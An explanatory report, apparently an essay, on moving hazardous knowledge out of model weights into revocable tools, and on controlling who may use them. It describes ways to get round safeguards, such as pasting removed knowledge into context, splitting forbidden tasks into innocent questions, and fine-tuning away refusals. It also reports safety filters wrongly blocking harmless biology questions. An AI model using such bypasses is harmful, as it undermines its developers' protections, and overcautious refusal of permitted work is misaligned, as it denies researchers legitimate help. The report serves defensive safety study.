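| Zhao and colleagues' database | about 46% | 0.7% |
| Each fact stated once | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Facts stored only under alternative names | about 33% | 6.2% |
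| Added entries with the same subject but a different answer | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Added entries that lead to the same answer | about 33% | 13.6% |

In one example from the last group, the researchers deleted the entry that named Washington, D.C., as the capital of the United States. The search instead returned an entry that named the city as the seat of the US government, and the model answered correctly.

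The 13.6% figure understates the problem. The model answered only about a third of the questions correctly before deletion, so it kept about two-fifths of its original accuracy. But the researchers designed that database to be difficult, and their software returned the closest entry even when nothing matched the request well, so a stricter search might have left fewer correct answers. The wording of the question made little difference.

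I would not read the 0.11% figure as proof that the weights are empty.

The same model completed 38.5% of the T-REx sentences without its database. Some of those sentences are easy to guess, but the audit may also have missed knowledge in the weights. Its software steered the model toward making a lookup, which returned "unknown" when retrieval was off. A model trained to copy lookup results may repeat "unknown" even if its weights contain the answer. Raeesi and Roed also didn't retrain the model, so their audit can't show whether training on some facts would bring back others, as it did in Deeb and Roger's tests of unlearning.

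The result for retrieval is better supported, and it means that an owner who withdraws a fact must also withdraw everything that implies it. Raeesi and Roed suggest deleting all entries similar to the target, or storing each fact once and having alternative names point to that record. Neither method would catch two dissimilar entries that reveal the fact only in combination. A 382-million-weight model may be unable to combine them, but a leading model often can, so the same deletion would protect less as models improve. An owner can avoid much of this difficulty by putting a hazardous subject in a separate database and cutting off access to all of it. The owner would still need to check the remaining databases for entries that give the same information.

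### From ordinary facts to hazardous ones

No published study appears to have tested externalisation in a hazardous subject. The LMLM and Co-LMLM experiments covered ordinary facts, mostly of the kind found in Wikipedia. *Deep Ignorance* came closest, with its open-book tests on dual-use biology.

Hazardous knowledge may also be harder to divide into entries. A birth date makes sense alone, but a step in a laboratory procedure depends on the other steps and the reasons for them. Zhao and colleagues regard externalising anything beyond facts about particular entities as an open problem. Co-LMLM's short pieces of text are more flexible, but Feldman and colleagues haven't tested them on long procedures. For now, a developer externalising a procedure would probably have to store whole documents and rely on data filtering to keep the same material out of the weights.

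### What a chemistry tool does and what the model does

When the capability is a skill, the external tool has to perform part of the task. One example from ordinary chemistry research is ChemCrow, which connects GPT-4 to 18 tools. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) used it to plan and carry out the syntheses of an insect repellent and three catalysts. Human evaluators gave ChemCrow 9.24 out of 10, against 4.79 for GPT-4 alone, according to *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry*. By May 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse was offering a hosted version called Phoenix.

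Caldas Ramos and Cox (2025), in *Molecules*, describe a successor with more than 30 tools. In their demonstration, a user asks for a way to make caffeine from ingredients on sale, and whether making 10 grams would be cheaper than buying it. The work proceeds as follows:

1. The language model divides the request into smaller tasks.
2. A synthesis planner, AiZynthFinder, works backwards from caffeine and finds a route with one step.
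3. Another tool looks up prices.
4. A literature search looks for the reaction's yield, the share of the possible product that a chemist actually obtains. It finds no definite figure, so the model assumes 70%.
5. The model works out the quantities with the help of its tools, compares the costs and writes a report.

The planner does the specialised search, but the model needs enough chemistry to describe the molecule precisely, notice that the yield is missing and choose a reasonable substitute. Interpreting laboratory results takes even more knowledge. According to *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), the same measurements can support several explanations, and a system should keep the alternatives open. If a developer removed all chemistry from the weights, the model therefore couldn't use the planner well.

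The division of skill between the model and its tools can also shift. In *DeepRetro* (2025), the language model proposes each backward step, and conventional software checks whether it is chemically valid. Much of the planning skill is then in the weights, so cutting off the software would remove the checks but not the model's ability to propose steps. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) describes a team that fine-tuned a downloadable model with seven billion weights on 1.28 million questions and answers about reactions, including how to plan single steps.

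Tools still add a lot. On a benchmark of specialised chemistry tasks, Molecules scored 60.2% with tools, while ether0, a model trained for those tasks, scored 43.7% without them. But ether0's score shows that a model can have considerable skill without tools.

### Checks on regulated substances

Some chemistry systems already restrict what users can ask. One company's service can screen molecules for controlled substances and chemical weapons, and it has a filter meant to refuse unsafe requests. Caldas Ramos and Cox don't report how many unsafe requests the filter catches or how many legitimate ones it blocks. The service's synthesis planner, AiZynthFinder, is open source, so the filter restricts use of the service but not of the planner itself.

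*Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) recommends separating capability from permission. The language model can propose an experiment but shouldn't have unlimited authority to have a robot run it. Independent controls can include limits on which chemicals are in stock, a list of permitted actions, approval in stages and an emergency stop. The review also argues that safety can't depend only on one generative model approving another.

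The owner of a revocable tool should check requests on their own server rather than rely on the language model to refuse dangerous ones. The server can compare every requested molecule with a list of regulated substances, whichever model sent the request. The list won't cover every dangerous molecule, so the owner may still want a person to review unusual requests.

### What each interface reveals

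The owner also has to decide what the tool returns. The caffeine request could have at least four kinds of answer:

| The tool returns | Answer to the caffeine request | What the model still has to do | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source documents | Papers on the reaction and suppliers' price lists | Find a route and calculate the cost | The method, plus other material in the documents |
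| A worked answer | The route, quantities and total cost | Explain the result | How to make caffeine |
| A verdict | "Buying is cheaper" | Pass on the verdict | Which option costs less |
| A finished product | 10 grams of caffeine in the post | Place the order | Little about the method |

Source documents reveal the most, and the user can apply them to questions the owner never saw. They also require the most skill from the model. A worked answer reveals one method at a time, but a user who keeps the answers can build a collection that remains useful after access is revoked.

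A tool that returns only a yes-or-no verdict reveals much less, because each answer carries at most one bit of information. But twenty well-chosen questions can single out one possibility among about a million, so the tool's owner still has to limit how many related questions a user can ask.

A finished product reveals little knowledge but can be the most dangerous thing for a tool to return. Mailing someone caffeine is harmless, but someone who receives a working exploit can use it without understanding it. A security team may need only a verdict. The tool could keep the exploit on its server, test the flaw on an isolated copy of the team's own software, and report only whether an attacker could exploit it.

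The drawback of this protection is that legitimate users can't check a conclusion without seeing the calculation behind it. In the caffeine demonstration, the model's comparison depended on an assumed yield of 70%. A chemist who received only "Buying is cheaper" wouldn't know about that assumption and so couldn't question it.

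## Relearning from text supplied in the context

An external tool is useful only if the model can work with information it wasn't trained on. When an approved database returns a virology paper, the model has to understand the paper, find the relevant part and apply it to the user's question. The paper reaches the model as ordinary text in the context, so the model can use it just as well if a user pastes it in from a website or a stolen database.

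### Why perfect removal is not enough

Shumailov and colleagues call this problem ununlearning. Someone uses the context to teach a model what its developer removed or never let it learn. In symbols, if *M* is the original model, *M*′ is the model after unlearning and *X* is the removed knowledge, an attacker wants a prompt for which

*M*(*X*) ≈ *M*′(prompt + *X*).

With the right text in its context, the unlearned model then responds much as the original did.

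Language models can often do a new task from a description or a few examples. Even a model that never trained on a subject can therefore pick it up from a prompt, so better unlearning doesn't solve the problem.

A user can give a model knowledge missing from its weights by describing the forbidden concept in terms the model already knows, such as describing a tiger as a big, striped cat, or by pasting in the information itself. Pasting is the greater concern for external tools, because the best data to move into a tool are those that a model can't derive. A developer can keep these data out of the weights, but anyone who has a copy can give it to the model.

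Shumailov and colleagues show by argument that removal can't guarantee safety, but they ran no experiments to measure how much text an attacker would need or how well the model would then perform. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) offers some evidence for one type of skill. The researchers made three models unlearn 20 standard algorithms and tested whether the models could reinvent them. Without hints, nine of the algorithms were not recovered by any model. With explicit hints in the prompt, unlearned versions of one small model recovered one algorithm 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for the original model. A little guidance can therefore sometimes make up for a missing skill, but a textbook algorithm is much shorter and easier to describe than most hazardous tasks.

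Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need content filtering, which screens requests and answers while the model is in use. Only developers who host their model can rely on filtering, and the researchers expect it to be imperfect even then. Whether a request is harmful often depends on its context, and an attacker can split a forbidden task into innocent-looking questions. A refusal can also suggest to an attacker that the recipe they asked about is dangerous.

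### The open-book experiment

For their open-book test, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts of biology papers in the WMDP team's collection. They asked for questions that an expert could answer without the abstract, and that a non-expert would find hard without it and trivial with it. Each question had a closed-book and an open-book version.

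The filtered models did well on the open-book version. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but none of the defences withstood an attacker who used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

Removable modules probably have the same weakness as filtering. Shilov and colleagues expect that a model trained with SGTM could still use hazardous text supplied in its context after the developer deletes the reserved weights, and they regard removal as one layer of protection among several.

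The open-book questions, however, were meant to be trivial for anyone with the abstract, so a person could have answered them without the model. The result shows that filtering doesn't stop a model from using hazardous text, but it doesn't show that the model would add much to what a reader could do alone.

### A defence that also disables the tool

Circuit breaking could be added to filtering to stop the model from using a virology paper that a stranger pastes in, but it would also make the approved database useless. The model processes a paper the same way whoever supplied it, so if it can use papers from the database, it can also use those a stranger supplies.

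The developer of a hosted model may be able to avoid this dilemma. Because circuit breaking works through adapters, a server could attach them for ordinary users and leave them off for approved ones. An ordinary user who pasted in a virology paper would get little help, while an approved virologist could use the database normally. O'Brien and colleagues did not test this arrangement, which might make the public version worse at reading harmless papers on related subjects.

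A developer could also try adapting the server-written marker from *Mark, Don't Erase* by training a model to use hazardous passages only if the server has marked them as coming from the approved tool.

Neither approach helps with open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can remove the adapters or write the marker themselves.

### Restoring the use of supplied text

Unlearning can damage a model's ability to use supplied text, even when the developer wants to keep that ability. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) measured this damage and proposed a repair in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*. They focused on harmless material, such as copyrighted chapters or personal records, that a company must remove from a model but that a user might legitimately paste in later.

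The researchers tested two models, Gemma-2B-IT (about two billion weights) and Qwen3-8B (about eight billion), on TOFU, a dataset about fictitious authors. They made the models unlearn 5% of the data, then asked about the removed facts with and without a passage that stated the answer. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1.

All six unlearning methods tested made Gemma worse at using the passage, by 15.5% to 100%. On Qwen, five of the six reduced performance, by 13.4% to 100%. RMU, which pushes the model's activations in a random direction, was one of the most damaging. Gemma treated with RMU produced a string of unrelated words when asked to name an author born in Kuwait City, even though the passage included the name.

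Peng and colleagues attribute this to what the methods train for. Most penalise the model for producing the removed facts and reward it for keeping everything else, but don't specify what it should do when a removed fact appears in the prompt. The penalty then spreads to that case too. The researchers therefore added a third term, so that the training minimises

*L* = −*λ*₁*L*(forget) + *λ*₂*L*(retain) + *λ*₃*C*,

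where the *λ*s set the importance of each aim. To calculate *C*, they show the model being trained and a frozen copy of the original the same question *q* and passage *c*, and compare the probabilities that the two give to each possible next token:

*C* = average of KL(*p*(· | *q*, *c*) ‖ *p*₀(· | *q*, *c*)).

Here *p* is the current model's set of probabilities and *p*₀ is the original's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets are identical and grows as they differ more. The new term applies only when the passage is present, so the model can still forget the fact when the passage is absent.

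The researchers added the term to three of the methods, including negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to disfavour the answers it should forget, and UNDIAL, which trains it towards altered answers. The table shows the graders' scores before and after the change:

| Model and method | Without the passage (lower is better) | With the passage (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
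| Gemma, NPO | 0.19 → 0.25 | 0.81 → 0.98 |
| Gemma, RMU | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.99 |
| Gemma, UNDIAL | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.14 → 0.20 | 0.84 → 0.95 |
| Qwen, RMU | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.97 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.97 → 0.98 |

The repair restored very little of the removed knowledge when no passage was supplied, and the models' scores on other material changed by at most 0.03. In one example, the repaired RMU model also worked with a paraphrased passage and with one that gave the parts of the author's name separately. Noisy or contradictory passages lowered the scores, but the repaired models still scored much higher than the others.

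This would help a developer who wants to connect an existing model to an external tool and can't afford to train a new model on filtered data. The developer could make the model unlearn a subject and still let it read about that subject in an approved database. But the repaired model would read text from any other source equally well, so the developer would lose the protection that RMU or circuit breaking gives against pasted documents. The models tested on TOFU also learned its facts through fine-tuning, so the results may not apply to hazardous knowledge learned in pre-training.

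Xu and colleagues found that five worked examples from the removed material did not restore a model's performance once unlearning had made the whole model collapse. Such a severely damaged model would also be useless to approved users.

### Training a model not to look things up

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, tried to stop models from recovering removed facts through tools while keeping their other uses of tools intact. They assumed that a developer releases the weights and that someone else then connects the model to search tools of their own choice. They tested this on facts about public figures and about the Harry Potter books, using NPO as the main unlearning method. Higher scores mean that the model reproduced more of the facts it was supposed to forget:

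| | Public figures, Qwen3-4B | Harry Potter, Qwen3-4B | Harry Potter, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no tools | 57.7 | 37.9 | 17.7 |
| Original model with tools | 74.6 | 43.3 | 34.9 |
| Unlearned model, no tools | 44.6 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Unlearned model with tools | 68.6 | 29.8 | 32.9 |
| Unlearned model with tools, after extra training | 47.5 | 15.8 | 22.4 |

On public figures, the unlearned model with tools scored higher than the original model without them, so the tools more than offset the effect of unlearning.

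The extra training took place in simulated environments with search engines, databases and similar tools. For questions about the removed facts, another language model scored the tool calls and their results as well as the final answer. The model being trained earned 1 point for declining without revealing the fact, lost 0.5 for using a tool to look for it and lost 2 for giving it in the answer. For other questions, it earned points for correct answers and lost them for needless refusals.

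In the three tests, this closed about 88%, 70% and 46% of the gap that tools had created between the unlearned model's scores. The NPO-treated model's score on related facts about public figures that it was meant to keep also fell, from 60.6 to 55.8.

The method mainly changes whether the model looks for and repeats a fact, and has little effect on whether it could understand the fact. It therefore resembles refusal training, and someone with the weights could probably undo it in a similar way. It also has the same problem as circuit breaking, because a model that has learned not to look up virology won't look it up in an approved database either. Chen and colleagues suggest combining their training with access controls on the tools.

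### What a model adds for someone who has the text

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can search for harmful information does not need a model. Their argument is stronger for looking up one answer than for combining many sources, correcting mistakes or carrying out a long plan. *CLBench-V* (2026), a benchmark that uses scientific papers, maps and other visual material, similarly distinguishes between finding evidence in the context, applying new information and learning new knowledge.

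#### Novices with and without the key paper

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little biology experience difficult tasks from eight benchmarks, allowing up to 13 hours for some tasks. Participants worked either with several leading language models of mid-2025 or with the internet alone. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The participants without models could search for anything they liked, so searching was a poor substitute for a model on most of these tasks.

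The exception was a benchmark of long virology tasks, for which the researchers gave participants the key paper. Participants with language models scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582, which the researchers considered statistically similar. They suspect that a model would have helped participants find the right literature, but that having the paper made this unnecessary.

This supports the view that a model adds little for someone who already has the right document, but the evidence is weak. The researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions on that benchmark, and some of the models refused to help. The study also can't show what a filtered model would add, because the models could answer from their weights as well as from what they read.

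#### Correcting mistakes

A person can have the right document and still misunderstand it. Zhang and colleagues used language models to label participants' written answers. They estimated that giving participants access to language models increased the share of answers in which someone corrected a major error by 37 percentage points. They found no significant change in how often participants explained or researched things independently. They suggest that correcting errors may account for more of the improvement than gathering information does.

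If so, having the document removes only part of a model's value. But the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 67 points. Also, only 12% of participants rated error detection as the most useful kind of help.

#### OpenAI's tests with web browsing

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how capable a well-funded attacker could make gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They trained one version for biology and another for cybersecurity, and gave both a web browser.

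In biology, most of the improvement came from removing the model's refusals and from browsing. The model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that. Access to the published literature evidently didn't give it the practical judgement to notice those mistakes.

Browsing helped much less in cybersecurity. The model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up information that helped it make progress only 4% of the time. The researchers had blocked websites that gave away the solutions, which probably lowered that figure. But most of the failures they observed were general problems that a document would not have fixed, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach.

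These results suggest that pasted text is a bigger threat to a locked database than to a locked tool that performs a skill. Someone who obtains the database's contents can paste them into any capable model's context, but articles about exploits are a poor replacement for a tool that can build exploits.

The model seems to have known a good deal of biology already, so the biology result doesn't show how well browsing can replace missing knowledge. OpenAI had filtered the pre-training data and roughly halved the amount taken from several biology datasets, but the model's biology scores were still about what its general ability would predict.

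#### Combining many sources

A model could help most when there is too much material for one person to read. Based on O'Brien and colleagues' training figures, the documents in the WMDP team's collection average roughly 6,000 tokens, so a million-token context would hold only about 160 of the more than 24,000 documents. To use the rest, the model would need search software and enough understanding of the subject to know what to look for.

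*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models use material they have never seen. Experts wrote 500 contexts, such as the legal system of an invented country or the manual for a new product, and 1,899 tasks based on them. Each context contained all the knowledge its tasks required. The inputs averaged about 10,400 tokens, and the longest had 65,000.

Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Without the context, the solving rate was below 1%. The models were better at finding and applying explicit rules than at working things out from evidence. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks about laws and regulations, but they solved an average of 11.8% of tasks that involved finding patterns in data or reasoning about a simulated environment. Longer inputs also lowered the scores.

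The models usually failed because they ignored or misapplied the text they were given. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that twelve existing methods for helping models use the material worked little better than simply giving them all of it. It also traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the task or the context, so missing information can't explain most of the failures.

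The benchmark's scoring understates the models' ability, because a model had to meet every criterion to solve a task, and tasks had 16.6 criteria on average. A model that met each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about 17% of such tasks. An expert might find an answer that is 90% right very useful, but it would help a novice less, because they may not know which part is wrong.

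#### Long tasks and newer models

The models in these studies date from 2025, and newer ones are much better at long tasks. In the gpt-oss tests, no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints, whereas the snapshot of Claude Opus 5 usually succeeded in the AI Security Institute's test on a different network. The Institute's test measured skill rather than the use of supplied documents, but a model that can follow a long plan and recover from mistakes should also make better use of a large collection of papers.

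A leaked database can therefore become more valuable after the leak. A thief who can't make sense of ten thousand unpublished laboratory records today could give them to a better model next year. This gives the database's owner another reason to return worked answers or verdicts instead of source documents.

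## Controlling who may use the tool

Restricting access to a tool on a server helps only if its owner can tell a real virologist or security engineer from someone posing as one. The owner has to decide who may apply, what proof to ask for, what each level of approval permits, how to tie a permission to a particular request, and what to log.

Anthropic and OpenAI have made all these decisions for their cybersecurity programmes, which mostly relax the safeguards on a hosted model for approved users rather than supply a capability that the main model lacks. OpenAI also offers some of these users specialised models. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes one of them, GPT-5.6-Cyber, as the general model GPT-5.6 Sol with further training in tasks such as finding unknown flaws and developing exploits. This model is closer to an external tool,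 because the additional skill is in separate weights that OpenAI can withhold. But GPT-5.6 Sol keeps whatever cyber skill it already had, behind safeguards that a jailbreak might defeat. The programmes are most useful here as examples of how to control access, since nearly all of their checks would work just as well for an external tool.

### Why the user matters as well as the request

The text of a request often doesn't show whether answering it is safe. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, but someone who wants a virus to escape immunity might need it too. Refusing everyone blocks the researcher, while answering everyone lets an attacker split a forbidden project into innocent-looking questions. The user can explain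 why they are asking, but anyone can invent an explanation.

Wybitul proposes refusing such requests by default and answering them only for users who have passed a check outside the conversation. The provider would sort sensitive topics into categories and choose a check for each. For a moderate-risk category, an identity check costing less than $2 per user might be enough, mainly because it leaves a record that deters misuse and helps investigators. For a high-risk category, the provider could ask for an official certificate for work with dangerous pathogens. A classifier would assign each answer to a category, though removable modules like GRAM's could also enforce the categories.

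Nobody has tested this proposal, but Wybitul used Anthropic's data on how people use its models to estimate how much a deliberately crude version would inconvenience ordinary users. Requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect about 0.85% of queries. An equally crude rule for cybersecurity would probably affect far more, because so many people use language models for programming.

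### Two cyber programmes

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak, also known as Trusted Access for Cyber. It gained two tiers, Blue and Red, in August, as The Stack reported in *OpenAI rolls out new access levels for members*.

| | Anthropic's programme | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Defense, Red Team, Specialized | Blue, Red |
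| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations for Defense; only organisations for the other two | Individuals and organisations for Blue; only organisations for Red |
| Users per organisation | No default cap for Defense; 75 for Red Team; 25 for Specialized | Approved internal users |
| Who decides | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government for Specialized | OpenAI, after an outside company verifies the business |
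| What approval changes | Fewer blocks on security work, depending on the tier | Fewer refusals on some models; Red adds specialised models, but GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |
| Where the permission applies | A workspace, a role or, on some plans, everyone in the organisation | A project or role, off by default, and then individual requests |
| Data retention | Required, with some exemptions | No exemption by default; customers must arrange one separately |

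### Who may apply, and with what proof

Anthropic's Defense tier covers analysing malware, responding to incidents and confirming suspected flaws. An individual who applies needs a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both kinds of applicant also describe their security work. These details are enough to establish who is applying.

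For the Red Team tier, which includes exploit development, Anthropic also wants evidence that the applicant's job is to attack systems with permission. An in-house team must show that its company has an established security programme, for example through a current security certificate or a bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. The team must also name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide evidence of its skill, such as a redacted test report. A testing firm can instead point to a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw.

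Applicants for the Specialized tier must show that they have permission to test systems such as power grids or flight operating systems, and explain what they can't do with Red Team access. A company doesn't qualify just because it operates a power grid, since most of its defenders never need to attack one.

These requirements also exclude some honest people. A small testing firm without accreditation can qualify for Red Team access only if it has been in business for a year, has two certified testers and can show recent work for a client, so a new firm can't qualify however good its testers are. An independent researcher can confirm flaws with Defense access but can't get the tier for developing exploits. OpenAI similarly accepts individual applications only for Blue. Restricting individuals makes some sense, because an employer can supervise its staff and answer for them.

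A broader objection is that private companies decide who counts as a legitimate user. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access while it was still preparing a formal programme for its strongest models, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. A security company that gets a stronger model may find flaws and build products that its competitors can't match. Anthropic and OpenAI also earn money from the customers they approve.

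Some of Anthropic's criteria require judgements that a government might normally make. In an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page, the company said that it considers whether an applicant's legal environment could allow someone to compel access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass on or repurpose the capabilities.

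Publishing such criteria lets applicants see what they have to prove, but it doesn't give them an independent body to appeal to. Applicants whom Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence, but the company still decides.

### What each tier permits

Anthropic mostly divides its tiers by task, while OpenAI also divides them by model. For example, Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but leaves the standard safeguards in place on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, where only Red reduces refusals. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to organisations that have both Red access and approval for that model.

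Granting access separately for each model makes the rules harder to follow, but it accounts for changes in risk. It may be acceptable to let thousands of users get help with malware analysis from a weak model, while the same permission on a much stronger model could give them far more help than the owner intended. The owner of an external tool would likewise have to decide after each upgrade whether to transfer everyone's existing permissions to the new version or approve users again.

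Anthropic warns that approved users may still find permitted work blocked while it improves its classifiers. Some requests remain forbidden in every tier, including those for extortion or the mass destruction of data, and approval for cyber work doesn't relax the safeguards on biology.

False refusals are a serious problem for people without approval. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can "create high friction for some researchers". But a developer can reduce some of that friction without vetting anybody. Anthropic reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that an update had cut switches to a weaker model on biology questions by about 85%. Harmless questions about subjects such as symptoms and laboratory results had evidently triggered many of the earlier switches, and a better classifier helps the people asking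 them more than an application process does.

#### Serving people who never touch the model

An owner can also let people benefit from a tool without giving them direct access to it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how Anthropic does this with its Claude Security product. Customers can have Mythos 5 scan their own code and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes. They can't ask the model to write an exploit, because the product gives them no way to prompt it. Similarly, some of the external tools described earlier return a worked answer instead of their source documents.

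Anthropic applies a similar distinction to approved organisations that want to serve customers. An approved firm can apply to offer a service in which its staff run the model and customers receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. By October, Anthropic was also considering defensive products that customers can't direct, but not products that let customers prompt the model.

Such an interface lets an owner reach many more people, since the owner doesn't have to trust each of them with the model. The owner still has to check whose code they submit, because a list of flaws in someone else's software is useful to an attacker even without an exploit.

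### From an application to a single request

Suppose that Tarn, a fictional company, makes billing software for clinics. A customer has reported a flaw in its login page, its developers have written a patch, and its security team wants a model to check that the patch works. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out the steps that such a team would follow:

1. **Application.** An administrator at Tarn submits a form describing the company's security work and what the team wants to do. An identity verification company, Persona, then emails Tarn to verify the business, and OpenAI makes its own checks.
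2. **Decision.** OpenAI approves Tarn for Blue, which covers checking patches, but not for Red. For the moment nothing changes, because Daybreak starts switched off.
3. **Assignment.** The owner of Tarn's account creates a project for internal security work and switches Blue on for it. The change can take about 15 minutes. Tarn's customer-service chatbot stays in another project, since OpenAI forbids the use of Daybreak for customers' requests.
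4. **Request.** Mina, an engineer on the team, writes a program that sends the patch to GPT-6 Sol. The program uses a key, a kind of password for software, from the new project. It also has to name the Blue tier in a field of the request.
5. **Answer.** The key, the project, the model and the tier all match Tarn's approval, so the model handles the request with reduced refusals. It may still decline if Mina asks for something riskier.

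If Mina chooses GPT-6.2 Astra instead, her Blue permission has no effect and the standard safeguards apply. A key from the chatbot's project won't give her Daybreak access either. For people who use OpenAI's coding app rather than writing their own programs, an administrator must first give them permission to use a switch, which they then turn on.

Setting the permission for each request lets Mina's routine work stay under the standard safeguards. It also makes accidents less likely, such as a developer connecting the chatbot to a less restricted model. But it does little to stop someone who steals the security project's key, because the thief can fill in the same field. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also requires by default that programs connect from internet addresses the customer has listed in advance, which makes a stolen key much less useful on another network.

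Anthropic usually attaches permission to a workspace or a role, and it won't let a customer attach it to the default workspace. In its developer console, every administrator counts towards the caps of 75 and 25 users. If an organisation exceeds its cap, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. That gives managers a reason to remove people who no longer need access, which leaves fewer accounts for an attacker to steal. Customers on Team plans can't limit access this way, because approval covers everyone in the organisation.

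If Tarn were using a locked tool, the same checks could decide whether the server passed Mina's request to the tool. Without approval, the model would be unable to do the work, whereas today it would be able to do it but might decline.

### What to log, and who can read it

An owner who keeps no record of requests is unlikely to notice misuse in time to withdraw permission. Anthropic therefore requires data retention in its programme, and by default its staff can review conversations that automated systems flag. It exempts some organisations that already have a zero-retention agreement, and it plans to let eligible customers keep the records in cloud storage they control. OpenAI's Daybreak approval doesn't include zero retention, which OpenAI handles separately. Projects with zero retention generally need an additional safety-processing system before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

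Logging creates its own danger. Mina's request contains a description of a flaw and the code that fixes it. Until every clinic has installed the patch, anyone who reads the log could use it to attack the clinics that haven't. A virologist's requests could reveal an unpublished discovery. The owner of a locked tool would have to protect its logs nearly as carefully as the tool itself.

Verification makes the privacy problem worse because it attaches a real name to each request. Wybitul acknowledges the risk of surveillance and leaks, and suggests clear privacy policies and software that analyses usage without exposing individual conversations. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) reports an expert's concern that scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear their research interests will make them targets of intimidation or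 funding cuts.

An owner can limit the harm that usage records might cause by recording less about low-risk use. For example, counting a user's requests can reveal an unusual surge without anyone reading them. The owner could keep full records only for the most hazardous functions and restrict who may open them. This makes it harder to spot a patient attacker who makes a few ordinary-looking requests each week, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff for most tools.

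### Matching the checks to a biological tool's risk

Biological tools range from programs that predict whether two proteins will stick together to models trained on dangerous pathogens, so one set of checks can't suit them all. Carter and Butchello, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, propose four risk levels. The checks depend both on the level and on whether users download the full model or use it through the owner's server:

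| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2: low | A broad model of protein or DNA sequences that nobody has validated in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3: medium | A model that redesigns a common gene-therapy virus to avoid existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
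| 4: high | A model trained on high-risk pathogens and validated with new experimental data | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

Developers decide on a level by considering how someone could misuse the tool and which factors increase the risk: new experimental data, the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, and predictions that hold across many organisms. The emphasis on new data fits the earlier conclusion that the best candidates for a locked tool contain information nobody else offers.

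The checks become more demanding in steps:

- To establish that someone is identifiable and legitimate, the owner checks an email address or phone number and looks for a connection with a relevant institution or group.
- To establish a reason for access, the owner also calls the person or examines an official ID, and looks for evidence such as publications that they belong to the scientific community.
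- To verify a specific project, the owner examines funding documents or the institution's approval, or contacts a colleague who knows the plans.

Companies that make DNA to order often run extra checks when a sequence resembles a pathogen's, such as requesting a biosafety officer's signature. Carter and Butchello consider lighter checks reasonable for software because a design on a screen isn't yet a physical organism. That argument is weaker for a tool connected to a laboratory robot, for which they recommend additional oversight.

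The framework came from interviews and a workshop with experts in biology, security and AI. It organises their judgement well, but it doesn't measure how many malicious users the checks would stop. A determined impostor could probably obtain an institutional email address, so the lower levels mainly discourage casual misuse and make users easier to trace.

#### How hosting can widen access

In every row of the table after the first, a hosted version is open to more people than the full model. The owner can accept weaker proof of identity for the hosted version because it can monitor use, screen requests and keep the safeguards in place, which it can't do with a downloaded copy.

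Hosting also helps people who are allowed to download a model but lack the computing power to run it or the expertise to install it. Carter and Butchello therefore distinguish openness from accessibility. Google DeepMind, for example, offers anyone a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, but lets only academic and other noncommercial users download the weights. The hosted version is more useful than the weights to a biologist who has only a laptop.

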